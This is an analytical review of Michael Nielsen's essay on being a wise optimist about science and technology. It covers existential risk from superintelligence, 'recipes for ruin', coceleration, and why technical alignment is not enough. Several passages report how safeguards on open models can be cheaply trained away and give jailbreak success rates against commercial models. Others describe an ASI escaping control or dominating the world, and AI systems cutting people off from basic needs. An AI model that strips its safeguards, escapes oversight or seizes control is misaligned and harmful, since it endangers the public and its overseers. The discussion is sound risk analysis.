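# Michael Nielsen's "How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?"

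## The essay and the dispute it entered

The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen published the essay *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* on his website on 1 December 2024. His *Projects timeline* gives its length as 34,317 words, which is as long as a short book. Nielsen believes that science and technology have made human life far better, but also that they may end it, perhaps through artificial superintelligence. He tries to work out whether someone who holds both beliefs can still be an optimist, and what such a person ought to do.

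Nielsen took up quantum computing in 1992, according to his *Biographical Background*, and later wrote the field's standard textbook with Isaac Chuang. In 2008 he gave up a senior university post to campaign for open science, a movement that presses scientists to share data, code and ideas. Between 2011 and 2015 he concentrated on AI and wrote a free online book, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. In *Which Future?* (2026), the text of a talk, he recalls that Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, credit the book with helping to bring them into the field. He took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined any further involvement. He adds in a footnote that fear of catastrophe was only part of his reason, since at the time he thought the danger was probably some way off. He is now a research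 fellow at the Astera Institute, a non-profit research organization whose motto is "The future, faster."

The doubts grew in the second half of the 2010s. Nielsen describes the conflict as "unpleasant, sometimes gut-wrenching", because science was the core of his identity as well as his job. He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist, and even taking his neural networks book offline, before deciding that these would be reflexive reactions and that he hadn't yet looked hard enough at the underlying issues. For a time he was deeply pessimistic. Then Catherine Olsson prompted him to ask whether a person could accept the danger and still be optimistic. The essay is partly a technical argument and partly a career decision, and it ends with his plans for what he will and won't work on.

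Nielsen's argument relies heavily on two definitions. He defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all human intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent person. He excludes tasks that people already do about as well as possible, such as noughts and crosses, and treats tasks where "better" has no clear meaning, such as writing poetry, as borderline cases. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to match an intelligent person. He declines to say how close the language models of 2024 were to either, and he compares people who answer claims about ASI by listing the failings of chatbots to people who refute a claim about rockets by discussing bicycles. He tentatively guessed that ASI was one to three decades away.

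Nielsen uses "existential risk" to mean a threat that could plausibly kill every human being. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in 2002, defined it more broadly to also include the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A lasting worldwide tyranny would fall outside Nielsen's definition, though he devotes a good deal of the essay to avoiding one.

The essay has three parts. In the first, Nielsen warns that growing knowledge may give small groups "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods of doing catastrophic damage. In the second, he tries to imagine a future worth wanting and asks how societies could get a better supply of what he calls hyper-entities. These are imagined future objects, such as a city on Mars, that people organize real effort around. In the third, he extends the idea of alignment from AI systems to civilization as a whole and looks for remedies. He takes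 as a premise that ASI is likely to hasten the discovery of recipes for ruin, and does not argue at length that ASI is dangerous. He warns readers who can't grant this premise even for the sake of argument that they will find little of interest.

### Accels, decels and Andreessen's manifesto

When Nielsen wrote the essay, much of the public argument about ASI was a dispute between two camps. The "accels" want to speed up work on ASI, and they deny or minimize existential risk from it. The "decels", or "doomers", think the risk is considerable and see little hope except in stopping. Nielsen traces the dispute to the puzzle of why violence has fallen and most people have become much safer over the past four centuries, even though technology has given individuals more and more power to do harm. He thinks many accels treat that growth in safety as close to inevitable, and therefore as other people's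 responsibility.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the technology investor Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023, is a well-known statement of the accel case. Andreessen argues that everything good comes from economic growth, whose only sources are population, natural resources and technology. Because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. He also argues that markets spread the benefits, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of its economic value and the rest goes to society. He therefore openly endorses accelerationism, by which he means deliberately propelling technological development.

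AI matters so much to Andreessen because he sees intelligence as the engine of progress and AI as a universal problem solver. He expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and to raise wages by making the people who use it more productive. His moral argument is that if AI would save lives, slowing it down causes deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

Andreessen's argument has some merit, because anyone who favours delay should account for the people who will die in the meantime of illnesses that AI might have cured. Nielsen himself writes of the damage that too much caution can do. But Andreessen counts only the lives that delay would lose. A delay that lowered the chance of a catastrophe would also save lives, and how many depends on a probability that he does not discuss in the manifesto. He mentions "existential risk" only in a list of names for what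 he describes as a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. He does say that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, and he makes a concrete complaint against one of those ideas, the Precautionary Principle, which he blames for holding back civilian nuclear power. He addresses the possibility that people might lose control of their machines only by declaring that humans will always be the masters of technology.

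Nielsen barely responds to all this in his essay. He names Andreessen four times. In Part 2 he lists him with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Bostrom among those who have recently sketched optimistic futures. He welcomes the sketches but remarks that the people offering them are not disinterested observers. He also thanks Andreessen in the acknowledgements, in a list of well over a hundred people that includes Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. He disagrees with Andreessen only in the other two mentions, both in footnotes.

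One of their disagreements is about whether love scales. Andreessen borrows from the economist David Friedman the idea that people do things for others out of love, for money or under force. He says that love doesn't scale and force has failed, so the economy should run on money. Nielsen answers that love, broadly construed, has scaled, in the form of norms and expectations that let people cooperate, and that the manifesto's other hopes depend on it. They disagree partly because they mean different things by love. Andreessen means affection as a motive for serving strangers, and he is surely right that it gives out quickly. Nielsen means something closer to the trust that strangers need before they will trade at all.

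The footnote on authoritarianism is weaker. Nielsen finds it ironic that Andreessen applies the word "authoritarian" to AI safety, given that Andreessen invested early in Facebook and has sat on its board since 2008. Nielsen gives no reference for Andreessen's accusation, and it is not in the manifesto, where Andreessen names authoritarianism as a general enemy without tying it to AI safety. Andreessen's ties to Facebook also do not show that the accusation is wrong. Nielsen does better in the body of the essay, where he treats the danger of tyranny as a serious objection to his own proposals.

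Nielsen mainly criticizes the accels as a group. He calls his descriptions of both camps "simple caricatures" that still contain much truth, and says his main aim is to bring out the assumptions behind each. His evidence is mostly personal impression. For example, he says he saw some accels celebrate the gutting of OpenAI's safety team in 2024. Andreessen does write in his manifesto that technology can solve any material problem, including those it creates, which supports Nielsen's description on one point.

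In the essay, Nielsen pictures accels free-riding on other people's safety work. He was more generous a few months later in a podcast interview with Sina Habibian (2025), *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology*. He said that some of the people who want to accelerate AI have thought very hard about what is best for the world, and that those who want an almost complete ban have the same motive. He compared them to Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, early researchers on carbon dioxide and climate who reached opposite conclusions from models that were each partly right. If that comparison is right, the camps disagree because nobody yet understands AI well enough.

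### Wise and foolish optimism

Nielsen's deeper complaint is about how people use the words "optimist" and "pessimist." Because the quarrel is so prominent, people assume that an optimist must deny the risk and that anyone who worries about it must be a pessimist. He thinks this confuses a belief about how dangerous the world is with a decision about how to respond. The philosopher John Danaher had already argued in his paper *Techno-Optimism* that techno-optimism takes several forms, some weak and some strong, which supports Nielsen's view that the accels have no special claim to the label.

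Nielsen illustrates foolish optimism with a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism", denies the cancer and lives as if healthy. A wise optimist accepts the diagnosis and works to overcome the disease. Nielsen also calls accels who deny existential risk the ideological descendants of the people who promoted asbestos and leaded petrol.

The analogy is good but limited, because it starts from a diagnosis that accels dispute. An accel could reply that treating a healthy patient for cancer also does harm. Nielsen partly allows for this by saying that accel optimism is foolish *if* there really is existential risk. The analogy does show that cheerfulness is no evidence about the size of a danger, but it can't show how large this one is.

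Nielsen's optimism is also more a way of acting than a forecast. He deliberately avoids timelines and probabilities of doom because he thinks prediction puts people in the position of passive outsiders to a future they are making. So a person could rate the danger very high and still be a wise optimist in his sense, as long as they worked to reduce it. Whether enough can be done to justify calling this optimism depends on his remedies.

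Nielsen and Andreessen seem intellectually close, since both draw on the physicist David Deutsch and the mathematician John von Neumann. Andreessen closes his argument with Deutsch's remark that people have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open, and Nielsen builds Part 2 of his essay around Deutsch's phrase "the beginning of infinity". Andreessen lists von Neumann among his "patron saints", and Nielsen quotes at length from von Neumann's 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, on why the useful and the dangerous in technology cannot be separated.

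### Coceleration

The policy that goes with wise optimism starts from differential technological development, which Bostrom defined in 2019 as slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. Informally, this means defence should advance faster than offence. The order in which inventions arrive can matter as much as the inventions themselves. Nielsen gives the example of an effective missile shield, whose effects would depend on whether it came before or after many countries had intercontinental missiles. He admits that it is often hard to tell harmful technologies from protective ones, and he deliberately leaves the terms loose.

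Nielsen coined "coceleration" as the verb form of the same idea. It means developing safety and capabilities together, on condition that safety stays sufficient. Safety here covers much more than how AI systems behave, and includes non-market safety, which companies have no short-term commercial reason to provide. A cocelerationist agrees with decels that the default outcome is likely to be very bad, but doesn't conclude that stopping is the only answer. Like accels, a cocelerationist takes seriously both the promise of ASI and humanity's long record of making itself safer. But accels tend to expect that record to continue, whereas Nielsen sees it as an achievement that people must keep working for, with greater and greater effort if ASI speeds everything up.

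Coceleration is conditional on sufficient safety, but Nielsen does not say how much is sufficient or who would judge. If safety fell behind, a consistent cocelerationist would have to hold capabilities back until it caught up. In a bad enough case, this would be hard to distinguish from deceleration. Nielsen also worries about coceleration's assumption, shared by nearly all accels and many decels, that the cure for technology is more technology. He suggests in a footnote that the right response may sometimes be to accept what we have, though he has no principled test for when.

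Nielsen holds the view rather loosely. When he began to think about AI safety in depth, eighteen months before publication, he was instinctively a decel. By the end of 2024 he said only that he had become more sympathetic to coceleration and thought it worth developing in detail. In March 2025 he told Habibian that his instinct was still to slow down "very strongly", but that he had little optimism about doing so.

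### Who took the essay up

Habibian's interview, which Nielsen dates to 27 March 2025, is the most direct response to the essay. Habibian called the arguments "very compelling" and said that he now felt trapped by them. He hardly contested the premise, and asked instead about the arguments' consequences, including those for libertarian ideas of freedom. *Michael Nielsen* (2024), a blog notice on Roland Tanglao's site, appeared a week after publication and was simply enthusiastic. In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, released *Michael Nielsen on Hyper-entities, Tools for Thought, and Wise Optimism* (2025), an episode of The Existential Hope Podcast whose title takes up two of the essay's themes. The Future of Life Institute's podcast of 6 June 2025, *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World?* (2025), is weaker evidence of interest in this essay. The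 topics in its episode notes, such as the dual use of understanding and "deep atheism", are closer to the essays on ASI that Nielsen published in April and May of that year. Reactions to those essays, or to *Which Future?* in 2026, belong to a later stage of his argument. Direct criticism of the 2024 essay appears scarce, and friendly interviews are a poor test of its argument because Nielsen asks readers to grant the main premise at the start.

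## Why greater knowledge could bring greater danger

Nielsen bases his argument on a rough graph with no units. As people understand the world more deeply, they make more powerful technologies, which give ordinary individuals and small groups more capacity to help and to harm. He leaves aside the leaders of great powers, who have long been able to end civilization, and asks how much damage one deranged person could do. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway but posed no threat to humanity. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted weapons that would kill nearly everyone. It never obtained them, but Nielsen thinks a similar group would find the task much easier today. If the capacity for harm keeps growing, such people may eventually be able to destroy civilization.

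Nielsen draws on von Neumann's 1955 essay to argue that nobody can keep the useful technologies and give up the harmful ones. Von Neumann, thinking mainly of nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate, argued that dangerous techniques are themselves useful or closely related to useful ones, and that the more useful they are, the more they can destabilize the world. In his words, "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He added that people had once absorbed the shocks of new technology by spreading over a larger area, but that the effects now reached the whole Earth. He offered no cure beyond patience, flexibility and intelligence.

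In *Which Future?* Nielsen adds his own reason, drawn from biology: someone who learns to control a system well enough to improve it can often use the same control to harm it. He concedes in a footnote that nuclear weapons don't fit this pattern, and that we can learn only from experience whether deeper understanding does more good than harm in our universe. If von Neumann's argument is right, benefits and dangers come mixed together, but it doesn't follow that the dangers will outweigh the benefits. Von Neumann thought the most hopeful answer was that humanity had come through similar tests before.

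### Power and control

Nielsen says he would probably leave this problem to later generations if ASI were not on the horizon. He expects ASI to steepen both curves, bringing forward both cures and the day when a small group can cause a catastrophe. ASI might also escape human control and become a threat itself, which is the danger most people have in mind. Nielsen thinks the most important issue is instead how much power the system confers, whether on its user or on itself. An ASI that obeyed every order would still be terribly dangerous if the orders came from Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo.

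Nielsen (2023) argues in a footnote to *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that if a malevolent ASI could use some capability to take over the world, a person using ASI purely as a tool could probably do great damage with the same capability. So finding a machine rebellion absurd doesn't rule out the danger. Nielsen (2025) complains in *ASI existential risk* that many people reject the idea of a rebellion and then dismiss existential risk along with it.

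Nielsen goes too far, though, when he treats control as secondary. The chance that somebody uses a great power catastrophically depends on how many people hold it and who they are. An obedient ASI controlled by one careful institution poses a very different risk from the same ASI on ten million laptops. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that ASI will spread and that people will be able to remove its safeguards.

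### Recipes for ruin and black balls

A recipe for ruin is a simple, cheap, easily followed method that a person or small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one. Nielsen illustrates the idea with ice-nine, a fictional form of water from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more ice-nine. The example shows how a small input could cause great destruction, since a single crystal would freeze the oceans without any large source of energy.

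Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, disputes the objection that ice-nine, if possible, would have formed by chance long ago. He argues that chance has tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, whereas a designer who understands water can search the promising ones. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they learned some chemistry, one of them could set the whole planet alight with a spark and a little oxygen. Nielsen did only basic checks on the chemistry, but the story illustrates how a civilization could live with a recipe for ruin for ages and have no reason to suspect it.

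To avoid arguments about godlike machines, Nielsen asks separately whether a recipe for catastrophe exists and whether an ASI could find it. The first question depends on physics and existing technology, not on AI. Optimists can hope that no such recipes exist, that ASI won't find them, that safeguards will keep people from learning them, or that nobody able to use one will want to. Nielsen strongly doubts all four. He doesn't estimate their probabilities, but a catastrophe would require all four hopes to fail. If each had an even chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be about 6 per cent.

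Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a similar argument by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it.

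Black balls are a broader category than recipes for ruin, since they need not be cheap or easy. Bostrom includes weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, and a worse version of global warming to which many people each contribute a little. He also sets a lower threshold for devastation, which is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Recipes for ruin are closest to "easy nukes", one of his four types of vulnerability, named after an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

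Nielsen prefers his own term, "recipe for ruin", but admits that it suggests a sharp category, whereas Bostrom's balls can be grey. Both terms also wrongly suggest that the danger lies wholly in the technology. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is immune. The order of discovery matters too, as with the missile shield, which might come before or after the missiles. Bostrom likewise describes vulnerabilities that open when somebody discovers an easy way to cause harm and close when protection becomes affordable.

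A dominant recipe for ruin is extremely hard to defend against in any environment, whatever other technologies exist. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, Nielsen says, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that led to it. He finds that example implausible and worries more about tiny self-replicating machines or organisms that spread unchecked. He notes that something similar happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when microbes began filling the atmosphere with oxygen and probably poisoned much other life. The comparison is loose because the process was slow and nobody designed it.

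Nielsen also argues that most possible technologies will never be invented, because there are so many possible designs. He sees this as a reason for hope, since institutions can then influence which technologies people find. But it also weakens his prediction, because recipes for ruin could be among the technologies nobody finds.

The risk of catastrophe grows with the number of people able to cause one, as an invented example (not from Nielsen or Bostrom) shows. If each of these people has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the risk from 10 of them is 1 in 100 million a year. With 10 million people, it is about 1 per cent a year and about 39 per cent over 50 years, though no individual is more dangerous than before. The risk over t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t), where p is each person's yearly chance and N is the number of people.

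The formula unrealistically assumes that people act independently and that one year's events don't change the odds in the next. Bostrom points out that a first attack would give everyone the idea, while a near miss might frighten governments into restricting access to the method. The result also depends heavily on a made-up probability per person per year. If that probability were one in a trillion, the risk from 10 million people over 50 years would be only about 0.05 per cent.

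### Four centuries of growing safety

Nielsen contrasts his first model with a second, which aims to explain why people became safer over four centuries even as technology made individuals more powerful. He gives the name "Kumbaya" model to the common explanation that cooperation, empathy and institutions improved faster than the dangers grew, so an individual's effective ability to do harm hardly changed. He compares this, only half in jest, to the moment in evolution when competing cells joined to form bodies. If the trend continued, people and machines might cooperate so closely that they no longer seriously harmed each other. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) also doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to dangers such as easily made nuclear weapons, and he warns against relying too much on governance.

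Nielsen said in 2025 that the best sceptical response to his argument was that humanity mostly permits innovation and deals with problems as they arise. He agreed that for every case like asbestos, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. But he argued that this works only while new capabilities arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that even experts can be taken by surprise. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

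The record of growing safety is also less reassuring than it looks, because figures on everyday violence measure frequent, small harms. Those figures could keep falling while the chance of one enormous harm rose. Something like this may have happened in the twentieth century. Nielsen notes that the great powers could not have threatened humanity's existence in 1900 but plausibly could by 1960. Still, his argument is an extrapolation, and the sceptics can cite four centuries of evidence against it.

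A different objection is that ASI may speed up science less than Nielsen expects. It might help surprisingly little if science is limited mainly by something other than intelligence. Nielsen takes this seriously and describes three barriers: some problems may be too hard even for an ASI, some discoveries need expensive equipment, and many need experiments. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could deduce that human beings are built from DNA, because that is an accident of history that somebody has to observe.

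Nielsen replies that the barriers are uneven. Where scientists already have accurate theories, an ASI could discover a great deal by thinking, much as people used existing ideas about computation to discover public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key. Elsewhere, he argues, robots could gather data far faster than people do. He expects ASI to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones. This is reasonable, but he doesn't give an estimate, and a general speed-up doesn't show that an ASI could easily discover recipes for ruin. The objection doesn't clearly favour the optimists either, because defences also need experiments, and then factories and public cooperation.

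### Can anyone test the premise?

Nielsen warns that he assumes his central claim, including the part about dominant recipes, instead of proving it. He says a full argument would mean conveying an entire culture, because people's views depend on intuitions they picked up in training. Physicists and chemists have often seen how much is hidden in matter, while economists have better intuitions about scarcity. In 2025 he described a long exchange with someone he greatly respects who thought the vulnerable world hypothesis extremely unlikely, and he admitted that neither of them could prove their case. Differences in training may well explain the disagreement, but that doesn't help an outsider tell whose intuitions to trust.

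Nielsen also attributes the lack of better arguments to three "persuasion paradoxes". The most convincing case for existential risk would be a detailed route to extinction, which nobody should publish. A strong enough argument would also lead people to act to avert the danger, making the disaster it predicted less likely. And any route that people can describe in detail does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence.

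These paradoxes excuse some vagueness, but less than Nielsen suggests. People with good reason not to publish a scenario may still be able to share it privately. Nielsen himself recalls that the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein went to President Roosevelt with detailed claims about nuclear weapons. People can also describe a danger persuasively without giving instructions. Nielsen mentions the scientists who publicly abandoned their work towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, after explaining why such organisms might overwhelm the biosphere. Their warning changed behaviour, as the second paradox predicts, but they were still able to give it. On the third paradox, people might be able to describe a route that only an ASI could make cheap, and that description would be enough evidence. The paradox allows for routes nobody can imagine, but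 gives no reason to expect them.

These obstacles make the claim hard to test. Nielsen acknowledges that they would exist even if the worries were "total baloney", and concedes that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies. The absence of a public scenario is therefore weak evidence for either side. One part of his case is easier to check. In *Which Future?* he argues that our ability to defend against threats does not automatically grow as fast as we discover them, because defence often moves only as fast as institutions do.

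Software would be a good place to check Nielsen's claim, because people can count flaws, repairs and attacks, and because he lists large-scale attacks on computer systems among the dangers. If AI helped people find flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, that would support his claim. But the number of flaws that attackers exploit would also have to rise to show that they had gained, since an unrepaired flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it.

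Even a clear result would provide almost no evidence about extinction, because ordinary software flaws are not recipes for ruin. Software is also unusually easy to defend, because maintainers can rewrite faulty code but can't change the laws of physics. A low rate of exploitation is reassuring only when society can survive the failures, and it might not survive even one use of a dominant recipe for ruin.

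## Why aligned AI would not be enough

Aligning AI usually means technical alignment, which is making AI systems themselves do what users intend within limits that society accepts. Nielsen compares it to building a car that goes where the driver steers and isn't too loud or dirty. He thinks that even if engineers solved this problem completely, ASI might still wipe out humanity, because people could use it, or a version without safeguards, to find a recipe for ruin. He therefore defines a broader Alignment Problem, which is how a civilization can keep enough safety to match the power of its technologies while preserving liberal values.

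Nobody can permanently solve the broad alignment problem, because every powerful new technology raises it again. Nielsen points out that even a society of machines that had killed every human would still have to stop its members from destroying one another. But part of his conclusion follows from his broad definition, since if alignment includes treaties, vaccines and police work, work on AI systems can only be one part of it. His more controversial claim is that technical alignment on its own is likely to bring the danger closer.

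### Aircraft and refrigerators

Nielsen's argument starts from the safety loop, his term for how a society notices a harm and changes products, rules or institutions to reduce it. The loop works quickly when customers can see the danger and suffer from it themselves. The de Havilland Comet, the world's first commercial jet, entered service in 1952 and soon had several fatal crashes. Its sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer jets. In *Which Future?* Nielsen blamed the Comet's square windows, but he added a correction on 16 March 2026 after Soren Bjornstad told him this was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report. The correction doesn't weaken his argument, because de Havilland did strengthen the cabin, the windows and other openings against metal fatigue. Nielsen adds that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in 50 years.

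Governments did more of this work than the example suggests. British authorities grounded the Comet in 1954, and government scientists traced the crashes to fatigue. Nielsen acknowledges that markets often have help from regulators. He also asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he had a free hand. The man chose rear-facing seats, which would be very slightly safer but passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strongly the market already demands safety in aviation. But airlines are also leaving out a safety measure here because their customers dislike it.

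Refrigerators are a harder case. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These were much safer in the home but damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand the damage. Customers had little reason to pay for a refrigerator that didn't damage the ozone layer, since everybody shared the harm. Governments responded with the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which moved the world from CFCs to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from the new market, so after some hesitation it supported the change. Nielsen wonders whether the treaties would have succeeded if Du Pont had fought them.

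His account stops there. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to phase them down. The switch from CFCs was still worthwhile, because CFCs also warm the climate, and generally more strongly. This later history supports Nielsen's view that societies have to keep solving the Alignment Problem, since CFCs solved the problem of ammonia leaks but damaged the ozone layer, and the HFCs that replaced them warmed the climate.

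Nielsen contrasts market-supplied safety, which companies have a short-term commercial reason to provide, with non-market safety, which they don't. Seat-belt laws are a simple example of non-market safety, because many car companies opposed them for a long time. He expects markets to do badly when a harm is slow, hard to measure, or spread across people who aren't the customers. Governments and campaigners can then get the harm addressed, as they did for the ozone layer, but this works best when people agree that the threat is serious, and they don't agree about ASI.

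### Better products, stronger systems

Nielsen thinks the market supplies most technical alignment. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots could embarrass their makers. Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, the press and governments to accept, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race towards ASI.

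Alignment research makes AI more pleasant and controllable in the short run, and sales of the fairly harmless early systems pay for stronger ones. The stronger systems may have dangerous abilities that nobody has noticed, and society may not be ready for them. Nielsen compares this to early twentieth-century physics, which looked entirely beneficial until people saw that it made nuclear weapons possible.

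Christiano defended his work in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed to get a simple method working before they could tackle harder alignment problems, and that RLHF had only a modest effect on the pace of AI. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what the models could do, and that the change would have been more abrupt when they found out. Nielsen calls the post "thoughtful but unconvincing" but doesn't answer these points one by one. He is probably right that RLHF helped make ChatGPT popular, but he doesn't show how much later a similar product would have appeared without it.

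Nielsen argues that there are always plenty of people willing to do what capital wants, so one more person working on the kinds of safety the market supplies adds little. But by the same reasoning, if somebody else would have done the same work, that person also does little harm by taking the job. The inventor of a method is harder to replace than one of the many engineers who later apply it, so Nielsen's complaint applies more to Christiano's early research than to the work of most people now doing alignment at AI companies.

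Some readers of Nielsen's 2025 essay thought he was saying that nobody should align ASI. In a postscript of June 2025, he replied that they had confused control over ASI with safety from it. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. A swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but one who focuses only on arm strength will eventually swim worse. This reply is fair, but it doesn't settle how inadequate alignment currently is. Anyone who thinks researchers are nowhere near being able to control an ASI will want them to spend much more time on alignment.

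### Versions without safeguards

An aligned ASI gives little protection against another ASI whose makers left out the safeguards. Nielsen expects armed forces, intelligence agencies and people who dislike restrictions to build such versions, often with the same techniques that companies use to make their products safe. He thinks this will be easier than building aligned systems, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about what an AI should refuse to do and keep changing their minds.

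He also expects the cost to fall. GPT-3 seemed huge and very expensive in 2020, but four years later many openly available models were far better, and some cost relatively little to train. A ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, would therefore cause only a short delay. The know-how would still spread through San Francisco, where AI engineers move between the leading companies, share houses and go to the same parties. Nielsen leans weakly towards thinking that open models make the world safer overall, because outsiders can examine them for faults.

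The evidence that safeguards are easy to remove is fairly good. Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues reported in 2023 that an openly released language model refused most malicious requests about a pandemic virus, while a cheaply altered version was much more helpful. In 2025 the Arc Institute released Evo 2, a model of DNA. The training data excluded viruses that infect humans and many other viruses, so the model performs very poorly on human viruses. But its developers published the model and the training code, and they warned that further training might undo this precaution. Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that people could do this quickly, and he notes that gene therapy researchers have legitimate reasons to try. He doesn't cite anyone who has done it, so the Evo 2 case suggests that the safeguard is weak but doesn't show that anyone has used the model to make a weapon.

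Safeguards on closed models can fail too, and a low failure rate is less reassuring when people can try again. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests launched in December 2026, includes attempts to trick models into helping with biological weapons. A single attempt succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting past Astra's safeguards within 24 attempts. Real attackers face other obstacles, since a company can close their accounts, and an answer that counts as a safeguard failure in a test may be of no practical use.

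Nielsen's argument assumes that many ASIs will exist side by side. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, objected that a single ASI might dominate the world, and that alignment would then be the goal after all. Nielsen replied that he had never denied that alignment was *a* goal, but had said that it served the larger goal of safety and that companies would probably always supply plenty of alignment. He added that alignment work had probably made a dominant ASI less likely but also brought forward the date at which one might arise, and admitted that the issue was "genuinely very complicated".

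Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange. Companies have a reason to supply the alignment that their customers notice, but a dominant ASI might need far more. A chatbot's politeness affects this quarter's sales, but few customers ask whether a system much cleverer than its makers would still obey them once it no longer had to. Work on that question could be technical and still not be supplied by the market. Nielsen mostly overlooks this possibility, although he does say that technical alignment and market-supplied safety are not identical.

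When a reader reposted Nielsen's 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, commenters raised related objections. One suggested aligning ASI to the principle that it shouldn't develop technologies faster than human institutions can cope with them, reasoning that an ASI should be able to spot dangers early, as people did with nuclear chain reactions and mirror life. Another argued that better defences only delay the problem, whereas an aligned ASI could provide a stable solution. But an ASI that refused to develop dangerous technologies would not stop another ASI from developing them. To do that, it would have to prevent people from building rivals, which Nielsen thinks would take something close to totalitarian dominance. The second commenter conceded much of this, writing that such an ASI would have to dissolve existing human institutions.

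A different commenter accepted that ASI may be dangerous whether or not people can control it, but thought that what to do about it depends on whether they can. If people can control ASI, companies and countries should coordinate its development. If they can't, it makes more sense to pause, or to prepare to live alongside machines that direct themselves. This seems right, and it gives alignment research a value that Nielsen doesn't count, because it is one of the main ways to find out whether people can control ASI. Losing control might also be dangerous without a recipe for ruin. Someone else on the forum pointed out that AI systems that already ran ordinary robots and infrastructure could cut people off from basic needs without inventing anything.

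### Safe matches

Nielsen's whole argument rests on the claim that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment. His best illustration is fire. One person can start a fire for nothing and cause enormous damage, and societies deal with this mainly through fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by trying to make matches safe. According to an estimate for the National Fire Protection Association that Nielsen cites, the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire in 2014 and still lost $55 billion, together about 1.9 per cent of the country's economic output. In 2026 he put the spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion, a figure that seems to include the losses.

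The numbers give some idea of how expensive it is to make the surroundings safe, even against a danger people have understood for thousands of years. In *Which Future?* Nielsen calls this work external alignment and says it has usually been slower and costlier than work on the product, with weaker market support. But he is too dismissive of making matches safer. Safety matches and child-resistant lighters prevent fires, even though neither would be enough without the building code.

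People who work on alignment often answer that they know governance matters as well. Nielsen replies that the two have to advance at roughly the same speed. At present, he says, alignment speeds up the market for AI, and governance then has to catch up. He would like progress in governance to determine how fast the market moves. He also thinks "governance" is too narrow a word, because no government decides what the laws of physics allow. His disagreement with alignment researchers is partly about timing, since research that would be useful in a world with strong defences could be harmful in one that had barely begun to build them.

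### Who gets hired

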